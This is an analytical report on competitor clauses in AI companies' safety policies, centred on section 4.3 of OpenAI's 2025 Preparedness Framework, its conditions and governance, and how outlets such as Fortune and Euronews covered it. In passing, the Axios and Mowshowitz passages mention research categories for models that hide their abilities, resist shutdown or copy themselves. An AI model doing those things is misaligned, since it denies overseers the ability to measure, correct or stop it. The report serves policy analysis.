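# Press and policymaker responses to competitor clauses in AI companies' safety policies

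## Safety policies and the clauses that depend on rivals

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. All four have published a safety policy, often called a framework, that explains how the company tests its models for severe dangers and what safeguards it will apply. Safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and security, protect against misuse, theft or loss of control of a model.

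All four have also published some kind of competitor clause, a passage that makes the company's protections depend on what other developers do. Safety policies began as voluntary promises, so the conditions a company attaches largely determine how far its policy binds it. Conditions about rivals are awkward because outsiders can seldom check whether they hold.

### How a safety policy works

Most policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with a published policy. Nine had set capability thresholds, nine had named conditions for holding back a release, and eight had named conditions for halting development. Most policies cover chemical, biological,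 radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They differ on how often a company must test and whether its last resort is to pause development or delete the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a fairly typical procedure. Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and judges whether the model has reached either of two thresholds, High or Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. At High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place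 before release. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has worked out what they should be. The committee makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee.

In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. The company concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding meant stronger safeguards were required.

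Companies also revise these documents, sometimes often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and *Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes that developers made to their policies.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The closest thing to a common promise dates from 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea hosted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies had joined by the time of METR's survey.

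In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatory companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how they would stay within them. The strictest promise is in the fourth paragraph, where each company commits, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

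The text contains no exception for what rivals do, but it lets each company define its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". Companies may base these thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or "other relevant risk factors". They may also change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publish their reasons. A company can therefore define its thresholds by reference to rivals' models and still comply with the text. If a threshold counts only dangers that no other model already poses, a very dangerous model can fall below it. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the same UK government release and added that regulation would have to accompany them.

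### Three forms of competitor clause

The most detailed study of these clauses is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), published in October by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in London. It found that at least six of thirteen published policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. The six belong to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The clauses are worded in three ways, and the differences matter for anyone trying to tell whether a company has relied on its clause.

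Some clauses let a company relax safeguards already in force after another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI's April 2025 clause works this way, as did the versions of Anthropic's policy from October 2024 to May 2025. The safeguards change only if the company decides to relax them, and OpenAI has promised to announce any such decision publicly.

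Other clauses make adoption conditional. The company describes safeguards that it thinks appropriate but does not firmly promise to adopt them until the rest of the industry does. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of certain protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025 but kept softer language to similar effect. A company can invoke this kind of clause when its rivals simply fail to adopt safeguards, even if none of them does anything reckless.

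Some thresholds are based only on the danger a model adds. Meta's policy of February 2025 places a model at the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. An equally dangerous rival model can therefore keep Meta's model below the threshold without Meta lowering its standards or making an announcement that journalists could report. Microsoft and Amazon have milder versions, in which they consider what a model adds to publicly available tools, which may include other companies' models.

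### The case for comparing with rivals

All three forms depend on the distinction between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses, regardless of what other systems already make possible. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available systems already pose.

There are good reasons to care about marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds very little danger if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Absolute risk is also very hard to estimate for catastrophes that have never happened, whereas testers can compare two models side by side. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, and total risk for dangers that AI would create, such as a system escaping human control. It adds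 that the increase should be given as a number of harms, never a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline used to measure it. A developer can compare its model with a world before modern AI, as OpenAI does when it measures help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021. Or it can compare the model with the riskiest system now on the market, as a competitor clause does. That second baseline rises whenever someone releases a riskier system. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

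Competition is another argument for these clauses. Safeguards cost money, delay releases and turn away some legitimate customers. If a careful developer adopts them alone and falls behind, users may move to a less careful one, and the careful developer loses any influence it had over industry practice and government. Williams and colleagues note that no company gives this reason in its policy, though they think it is a likely concern. They also point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, so caution may hurt companies less than they fear.

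### The case against

A competitor clause requires a company to establish facts it usually cannot know: that a rival's model has reached the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that loosening the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of the three. Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have reached a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess from outside, because some operate before release and companies keep others secret.

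The company that would gain from loosening its safety policy also judges whether a rival's conduct justifies doing so. At OpenAI, under the procedure above, the advisory group is internal and the leadership makes the final decision. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* repeats a remark by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the companies should not grade their own homework, and adds that they also write the standards. The Midas Project is a campaign group and its complaint is about safety policies in general, but it applies more strongly where a company's excuse depends on private guesses about a competitor.

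Critics also fear a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its protections because others have lowered theirs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raised this worry in 2024, before most of the clauses existed. It warned that counting competitors' expected models in the baseline could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues argue that defining risk relative to rivals lets the least responsible company set the standard for all. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. European transport regulation does contain a relative rule, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, whereas a competitor clause takes the worst practice as its reference point.

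The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral objection more bluntly, arguing that a laboratory that runs a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic is not excused by a second laboratory that is just as careless. One commenter replied that this misses the point because benefits matter as well as harms, and people work on advanced AI because they think their own contribution improves the odds of a good outcome. That reply supports taking part in the race more than it supports loosening safeguards, since the benefit was supposed to come from being careful.

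### A worked example

Much of the dispute depends on how the risks of different models combine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's model has a 2% chance per year of causing severe harm. A careful company has an equally capable model, with a 0.1% chance under full safeguards and a 0.5% chance under loosened ones.

Suppose first that misuse is the only danger and that misusers choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Anyone the careful company turns away goes to the rival, and anyone who could have succeeded with the loosened model would have succeeded with the rival's. Loosening therefore adds almost nothing to the total risk, which stays at about 2%.

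If the risks are instead independent and add up, the chance that at least one model causes severe harm is 1 − (0.98 × 0.999), or about 2.1%, with full safeguards and 1 − (0.98 × 0.995), or about 2.5%, with loosened ones. The total risk rises by nearly a fifth, even though the careful company's model is still only a quarter as likely to cause severe harm as the rival's. The company would therefore still meet the condition in OpenAI's clause that it stay more protective than its rival.

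Reality probably lies between the two cases and varies with the danger. According to Williams and colleagues, the first case applies to misuse only if misusers know which model is weakest, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. Accidents fit the second case better, because a chatbot's bad medical advice harms more people when more people use such chatbots. Loss of control also fits the second case better, because two models that each carry a 1% risk could create twice the risk of one. Adding the risks together overstates the total somewhat, as a footnote to *marginal risk is bs* acknowledges. Developers use similar technology, so their models may all prove safe or all prove unsafe, and a second catastrophe would add little harm if the first had already killed everyone.

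The invented example can also include four careful companies alongside the weak one. Each careful company's model starts at 0.1% risk. In every round, each of the four loosens a little, which adds 0.4 percentage points to its own model's risk. All four remain safer than the weak company, which stays at 2%.

| Round | Risk of each careful company's model | Combined yearly risk, five companies |
|---|---|---|
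| Start | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 8.5% |

After four rounds, the combined risk has more than tripled, and no other company has matched the weakest. Each could describe all of its steps as small. If the weakest company's risk then rises to 3%, the others can start raising theirs again.

OpenAI's clause also requires that the adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which might stop this. But OpenAI puts no number on "meaningfully", and a company that believes in the first case, where misusers just switch models, will calculate an increase of roughly zero each time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposes that companies or regulators set a tolerable level of risk beforehand and compare each increase with it, since small increases can otherwise add up to an unacceptably dangerous technology. In the example,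 a ceiling of 3% on the combined risk would let one careful company loosen to 0.5% and stop the second. Someone would have to add up the risks, though, and no company can see the others' figures.

### Looking for coverage

Where this report says that searches found no article or official response about a clause, one may still exist. One query of a news collection for OpenAI's clause returned stories on related subjects, including *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), published by the technology site The Next Web. None of the extracts returned named the clause, but each was only a few lines long, and the full articles may discuss it. Searches also miss paywalled articles, deleted pages, and reports that describe a clause in different words. The search tool could not even open the official text of the Seoul commitments, which is on the UK government's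 website.

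## What OpenAI's April 2025 clause says

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The competitor clause is section 4.3, "Marginal risk", which has one paragraph and three bullet points on page 12. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but Constantin reported that by August the company was rewriting it.

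### The trigger

OpenAI may use the clause when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Both levels refer to severe harm, by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes. It reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

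OpenAI rates models separately in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model rated High removes bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. In self-improvement, a model rated High would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model rated Critical can do AI research without people. One sign would be an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

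The trigger covers models that a rival has built but not released, which outsiders know least about. OpenAI promises to "rigorously confirm" that the situation has arisen, but it gives no method or standard of evidence for doing so, though it has both for its own models. Besides automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group can order laboratory studies or expert attacks on those models, and written reports record their capabilities and safeguards.

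That procedure is hard to apply to someone else's model, because a rival is unlikely to provide the kind of non-refusing version that OpenAI uses to test its own models. If OpenAI tested the rival's public product instead, a refusal would show that a safeguard had worked, but not what the model could do without it. The procedure would be easier to apply to a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because OpenAI's staff could remove the refusals themselves.

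### What OpenAI may change

Once OpenAI has confirmed the trigger, it "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in that capability area. A rival's release of a poorly safeguarded cyber model would therefore give OpenAI no reason to loosen its protections against biological weapons. The permission covers only safeguards, so OpenAI would still have to test its models and rate them against the same thresholds. OpenAI sets no limit on how long an adjustment may last and does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improves its own.

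The safeguards OpenAI could loosen differ by area. For a model rated High in biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external release. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, it requires only security controls, so an adjustment there could weaken only the protection against theft and intrusion.

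OpenAI does not say whether its promised halt to development at the Critical capability threshold counts as a safeguard that it could adjust because a rival had pressed ahead. This matters because a halt is the most demanding commitment in the framework.

### The conditions

OpenAI may make the adjustment only if it assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which includes risk from other companies' models as well as its own. OpenAI's pre-release staff reports estimate the remaining risk from one deployment, and the framework contains no procedure for estimating the risk from all companies' deployments combined. OpenAI makes the assessment of overall risk itself and does not promise to publish it.

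OpenAI does promise to acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment, but it could keep that promise without naming the rival, giving its evidence or describing which safeguards it had loosened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, liked the requirement because OpenAI would in effect be telling the world that another laboratory was acting irresponsibly. He also wanted OpenAI to name the other laboratory, describe what it was doing, and explain why this raised the risk so much that OpenAI felt compelled to break its own promise.

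Finally, OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival and share information that supports this claim. Its stated reason is to avoid a race to the bottom. The clause does not name who would receive the information, which could be the public, a government or an industry body. The promise to share covers only the claim of being more protective than the rival, so OpenAI could keep it without showing anyone why it thought the overall risk had not risen.

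Safeguards differ in kind, which makes "more protective" hard to judge. If one company refuses nearly every dangerous request but seldom monitors its users, while another refuses less but monitors closely, each could sincerely believe it was the more protective and loosen its safeguards because of the other's supposed carelessness. Mowshowitz saw this problem and suggested a stricter test, which neither company would pass. The company that loosens its safeguards should have a model no more capable than its rival's, and its protections should include everything the rival does and more, as judged by a trusted third party.

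He also thought the clause would make an easy excuse, especially when the rival is well behind. He believed OpenAI would probably be wise to keep its precautions anyway, for selfish reasons, and that recklessness at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek would not make it a good idea for OpenAI to be reckless too.

### Who could object

OpenAI does not specify in section 4.3 who would confirm the trigger or measure the overall risk. Under its ordinary procedure, the decision would fall to its leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates). Leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair to one-year terms, and may decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

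The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. These powers are the framework's only formal check on the chief executive. Mowshowitz gave this check little weight because the board had tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and he came back. The structure was still in place in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the advisory group as reviewing safety determinations and the committee, now attached to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as overseeing them.

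Employees can report suspected violations of the framework and ask for a summary of test results and recommendations. Outsiders have a smaller role. OpenAI will arrange independent testing of a model or its safeguards "if we deem" that a release warrants it, and the advisory group can choose to seek expert opinions. The framework gives no right of reply to a rival that OpenAI accuses of weak safeguards, and it gives no government body a role in the decision.

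### Rivals in ordinary release decisions

Other companies' conduct counts under Section 4.2 as well as Section 4.3. Section 4.2 sets out how the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the test every High model must pass before release. The group weighs the model's capability, the harm it could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". It judges that baseline by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

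Suppose OpenAI has a new model rated High for cybersecurity, and its monitoring misses more attackers than the advisory group would like. A rival is selling a similar model with weaker monitoring. Under section 4.3, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's failings, announce that it was lowering its requirements, and show that it remained the more protective company. Under section 4.2, the group could reason that the monitoring is sufficient because attackers already have the rival's model and OpenAI's would add little. The requirement would not have formally changed, so OpenAI would have no adjustment to announce.

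On a more cautious reading, the advisory group might review rivals' models under section 4.2 only to find out whether the situation in section 4.3 has arisen, and then apply that section's conditions. But OpenAI lists the baseline among the grounds for the sufficiency decision itself, and it does not connect the two sections. OpenAI separately promises to publish its reasons for each major release, including any decisive context. This offers some protection, because OpenAI should then disclose if a rival's model was decisive. However, it may redact or summarise these disclosures, and it need not mention a factor that contributed to the decision without being decisive.

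### The blog post of the same day

OpenAI announced the new framework in a blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and many readers will have seen only that. The post covers the clause in a single bullet point, "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape", which differs from section 4.3 in several ways.

| | Section 4.3 | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival does | Develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, without comparable safeguards | Releases a "high-risk system" without comparable safeguards |
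| What OpenAI confirms | That this has happened | That the "risk landscape has actually changed" |
| What OpenAI may adjust | Required safeguards in the same capability area | "Our requirements" |
| Effect on overall risk | No meaningful increase | No meaningful increase |
| Public acknowledgement | Yes, at no stated time | Yes, apparently beforehand |
| Level of safeguards that remains | More protective than the rival's | "More protective", with no comparison given |
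| Sharing information to validate the claim | Yes | No mention |

The phrase "high-risk system" blurs the distinction between capability and risk, on which the framework depends. "High" describes what a model could do without safeguards, so a model with High capability and excellent safeguards may carry little risk. The post also uses "more protective" without a comparison. A reader could take it to mean more protective than the industry's usual practice, or even than OpenAI's own earlier safeguards, but the comparison is only with the careless rival's safeguards.

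The post is firmer than the framework on timing. OpenAI wrote that it "would first" confirm the change and acknowledge the adjustment, which suggests that it would tell the public before reducing safeguards. But the post doesn't mention the baseline risk in section 4.2, so its readers would not learn that rivals' models can also affect ordinary release decisions.

### What the 2023 version had instead

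OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained no competitor clause, so its limits applied regardless of what other companies had released. OpenAI rated risk as low, medium, high or critical before and after applying protections, which it called mitigations. It could release a model only if the rating after mitigations was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. In February 2025, two months before replacing both rules, OpenAI repeated them in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025).

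The 2023 version already compared models with existing tools. It rated a model low risk for weapons of mass destruction if the model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. The 2025 version added a reference to rivals' models.

The framework's change log lists the clause as the eleventh of twelve entries. OpenAI says there that it will "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and outline its approach to "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases a High or Critical system. "Clarify" is an odd word for a new provision. The entry doesn't mention that OpenAI might lower its requirements, and someone who read only the change log would probably expect the opposite. Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log, because it is incomplete.

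The 2023 version also promised that independent third parties would audit OpenAI's evaluations and mitigations, but under the 2025 version they do so only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman called the new wording weaker but more honest, because he thought OpenAI had ignored the old promise.

### Whether the clause binds OpenAI

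Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how far the whole framework constrains the company. They used a method from affordance theory, which began in psychology and deals with what objects let people do. They judged whether individual passages allow, encourage, request, demand, discourage or refuse actions by OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee. Separately, they compared the risks that OpenAI tracks with an academic catalogue that sorts AI risks into 24 types.

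They concluded that OpenAI requests evaluation in only three of the 24 types and demands it in none, and that it encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm. They also concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, "especially if other developers do so". That phrase refers to the competitor clause. They count it as support for the hypothesis that, without outside regulation, developers will race to the bottom on safety.

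The paper's finding that the framework demands nothing is less damning than it sounds. One reason given is that the framework is materially only a PDF file, and any voluntary policy would fail on that ground. The reasoning is also inconsistent, because the paper finds that the same PDF "refuses" to let the advisory group block the leadership, and refusing is as strong as demanding in its scheme. The headline finding omits the conditions on the competitor clause, which appear in the endnotes. The listed limitations include not studying what the framework means for other developers, though a competitor clause is as much about them as about OpenAI. The evidence on who decides is much stronger, because it comes from OpenAI's own wording. It supports the worry that one person could approve an adjustment.

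Stein-Perlman agreed that the framework is too weak to constrain OpenAI, and expected the company to do whatever its leadership wanted. His post's subtitle on AI Lab Watch, a site about AI companies' safety practices, calls the framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". Yet he thought the marginal-risk section was good. He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival, but he preferred a company that promises to announce when it adjusts its requirements and to share its evidence over one that promises nothing. He added that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, if they ever were.

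These views are closer than they look. If the leadership can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, as Mowshowitz also stressed, then the clause gives OpenAI little new freedom, and its main value is the promise to tell the public. Stein-Perlman's case for the clause therefore depends on OpenAI actually using section 4.3 when a rival's conduct affects its decisions. If the advisory group can consider the same conduct under section 4.2, OpenAI can relax its standards without the announcement he valued.

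## How the press covered OpenAI's clause

OpenAI released the framework and the blog post on Tuesday 15 April 2025, and most of the news coverage appeared by that Friday. Some outlets put the clause in the headline, others mentioned it in a sentence, and at least one left it out.

### Where the clause appeared

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) came out on the day of the release and does not mention the clause. Axios reported that OpenAI had ended testing for persuasion, dropped the "low" and "medium" labels, and added research categories for models that might hide their abilities or resist being shut down. Its reporter interviewed Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, about the purpose of the changes.

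TechCrunch, a technology news site, and Business Insider both put the clause in their headlines. Euronews Next, the technology section of the broadcaster Euronews, did the same on Friday 18 April. Its report, *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025), opens with the clause and quotes the whole of OpenAI's blog passage on it. The copy that survives on a French digital newsstand has no publisher's name at the top, but the writer mentions that Euronews Next put a question to OpenAI and received no reply.

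The business magazine Fortune led instead with OpenAI's decision to stop testing models for their ability to manipulate people. Its 16 April article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), has one sentence in the third paragraph on what OpenAI might do if a rival released a dangerous model. The clause itself comes up only after five people have commented on other parts of the update, as "another criticism" of the framework.

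Smaller outlets, whose articles are undated, also varied in how much space they gave the clause. *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, on the AI news site The Decoder, has one sentence on it. *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, on the digital policy site Digital Watch, mentions it in the summary under the headline and again in the second paragraph. Alicia Shapiro's *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, in the newsletter AiNews.com, devotes a section to "the competitive clause". Shapiro, the newsletter's marketing chief, acknowledged that ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, helped with the writing.

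| Outlet | Date | Place of the clause | Conditions reported | Outside critic quoted on the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 15 April 2025 | Absent | None | None |
| Goldman and Kahn, Fortune | 16 April 2025 | Body | None | Max Tegmark, Gary Marcus |
| Euronews Next | 18 April 2025 | Headline and opening | All four in the blog post: confirmation, public acknowledgement, no meaningful rise in overall risk, "more protective" safeguards | None |
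| The Decoder | Undated | Body, one sentence | No rise in overall risk | None |
| Digital Watch | Undated | Summary and second paragraph | Caution and public transparency | None by name |
| Shapiro, AiNews.com | Undated | Second paragraph and its own section | All four, one of them wrongly | None |

A search for Reuters by name found no report on the clause. Five broader web searches found none from the Associated Press, Bloomberg, the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Financial Times, the BBC, the Guardian, Politico or The Verge. Because the broader searches did not name these nine outlets, they are weaker evidence that the outlets ignored the clause, especially for the newspapers behind paywalls.

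### Which document reporters quoted

OpenAI's blog post and section 4.3 word the same promise differently, so a quotation usually shows which one a reporter used. The phrases "high-risk system", "our requirements" and "risk landscape" appear in the blog post but not in section 4.3.

Goldman and Kahn quoted the sentence ending "we may adjust our requirements" and attributed it to the updated framework, but it comes from the blog post. Euronews Next made the same mistake with "risk landscape" in its second paragraph, then correctly credited the longer quotation to the blog. Shapiro placed the clause under the heading "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape", the label of the blog post's bullet point. Digital Watch put "high-risk" in quotation marks, and The Decoder paraphrased the bullet point without quoting it.

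Axios quoted OpenAI's warning that it is "on the cusp of systems that can do new science", which appears in the framework's introduction but not in the blog post. Axios is the only outlet in the table whose quotation certainly came from the framework, and it did not mention the clause. Reporters at the other outlets may also have read the framework, but everything in their accounts of the clause could have come from elsewhere.

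Because the press relied on the blog post, its coverage left out parts of the policy. None of the reports in the table mentions that the clause covers systems a rival has built but not released, that any adjustment must stay within one capability area, or that OpenAI must share information to support its claim to be the more protective company. Nor do they mention that rivals' models also count in ordinary release decisions under section 4.2.

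### Fortune's sentence on "critical risk"

Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would "even consider releasing" a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival lab had already released a similar one. This is the most alarming claim in the coverage, and section 4.3 supports only part of it.

The clause does apply to models at the Critical threshold as well as at High, so that part of the claim is supported. For example, a rival might release a poorly protected model that could attack well-defended computer systems without human help. If OpenAI confirmed this and met its other conditions, it could lower the safeguards it required for its own Critical model in cybersecurity. It might then release a model that it would otherwise have held back until the protections were stronger.

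However, the clause applies only if a rival releases a similar model without comparable safeguards. The sentence also omits the requirements that overall risk must not meaningfully increase and that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival.

Goldman and Kahn's wording also makes it sound as if OpenAI could release a Critical model only after a rival's release. Under the framework, OpenAI can release such a model whatever its rivals do, provided that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, although it must first halt development until it has specified the safeguards it needs. The clause concerns how strong those safeguards must be. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, so the April rules on that level were provisional.

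OpenAI caused some of the confusion. "Critical" was a rating of risk in its 2023 framework but a level of capability in the 2025 one. The sentence Fortune quoted from the blog post mixed the two ideas by using the phrase "high-risk system."

Fortune's next sentence has the same problem. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model posing more than a "medium risk", which is correct for the rating after protections. But under the old rules, OpenAI could still release a model with dangerous underlying abilities if protections brought its rating down from high to medium. Mowshowitz concluded that the two versions worked in much the same way for High models, though he still called the new wording a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments. Fortune's readers would have seen a change from never releasing models above medium to releasing high ones if they were protected,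 which is a sharper break than the two documents contain.

### Smaller errors

Euronews Next wrote that if another company released a threatening model, OpenAI "could do the same". Taken literally, this means that OpenAI could release a model without protections, which section 4.3 forbids. The article corrects this impression with a quotation two paragraphs later. It also states that OpenAI classifies risks as low, medium, high or critical, although the April update had just removed the first two levels, as Axios had reported three days earlier.

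Other mistakes favoured OpenAI. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI could adjust its requirements provided that overall risk did not increase, but OpenAI's condition is that risk must not "meaningfully" increase, which gives the company room for judgement. Digital Watch reduced the conditions to a promise of caution and transparency. It also credited OpenAI with no longer deploying models first and assessing them later, but OpenAI had promised since 2023 to assess models before release.

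Shapiro's version of the last condition was that OpenAI's safeguards would remain "more protective than the industry norm". She evidently supplied the comparison herself, since the blog post leaves it out. The framework compares OpenAI's safeguards with those of the careless rival, which can be a much lower standard. If, to use invented figures, most companies' models refused 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack and one rival's model refused 20%, Shapiro's reading would require OpenAI's model to refuse more than 95%. A 30% refusal rate would meet this condition as the framework words it, and only the separate test of overall risk could prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards that far.

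Axios misreported a different part of the update, saying that OpenAI was adding new categories, including one for models that could copy themselves. The 2023 framework already covered self-copying, as part of a category called model autonomy. The 2025 version moved it from the categories that OpenAI measures at every covered release to a list of research topics with no thresholds, a change that Axios's readers would have taken for an extra precaution. Mowshowitz objected strongly to the move as a demotion, because he thought that AI systems were acquiring these abilities quickly.

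Digital Watch and Shapiro both wrote that the clause "reflects growing competitive pressure", in sentences so alike that they probably had a common source. Both presented this as fact and gave no evidence for it. OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's unprotected system raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Commercial pressure may well have played a part too, but that is an inference about OpenAI's motive.

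### What critics and defenders told reporters

Only Fortune quoted named critics on the clause. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, told the magazine that the line foreshadowed a race to the bottom. He wrote that OpenAI was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". He said competitive pressure governed the company's decisions and that OpenAI had been eroding its promises little by little. He also took OpenAI's proposed social media platform as a sign that the company would become a surveillance business selling private data.

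Marcus was right that the promises are not fixed, and Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with being open about this. But the policy is voluntary, so OpenAI could change it just as easily without the clause. Marcus's remark about motives is harder to assess because nobody outside the company could see how it made its decision. The social media platform has no bearing on safeguards for dangerous models.

Marcus's prediction of a race to the bottom deserves more weight. Fortune did not report that OpenAI had promised to stay more protective than a careless rival, or that it had said the promise was meant to avoid such a race. That promise only partly answers Marcus, because it limits how far any one company can lower its safeguards but does not stop all of them from lowering theirs.

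Later on 16 April, Fortune added to its article a statement from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival. "The race to the bottom is speeding up", he said, and he accused AI companies of openly racing to build systems they could not control while admitting the danger. Fortune placed the statement directly after the quotation from the clause. But the part it printed doesn't mention rivals' safeguards or OpenAI's conditions, and could have been a response to almost any news of a company weakening a safety policy, so it is better evidence of Tegmark's view of the industry than of his view of the clause.

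According to Goldman and Kahn, several experts praised OpenAI on social media for publishing the framework voluntarily, for its clearer risk categories and for its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, thought it useful for companies to share their thinking openly, but worried that they were moving the goalposts just as their systems were getting closer to these risks. Agarwal told Axios that the framework was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

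None of these people defended the clause, at least in what the outlets printed. Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz, who supported it with qualifications, were writing elsewhere. Fortune's readers heard about the clause only from people who opposed it, and Euronews Next included no outside comment.

### Other OpenAI stories that week

Coverage of the clause competed for space mainly with coverage of the removal of persuasion. Fortune led with the removal, perhaps because it affected products already in use, while the clause described a situation that had not yet occurred. OpenAI had rated its recent models "medium" for persuasion. It said that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed solutions across society. It would rely instead on its rules against using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for misuse after release.

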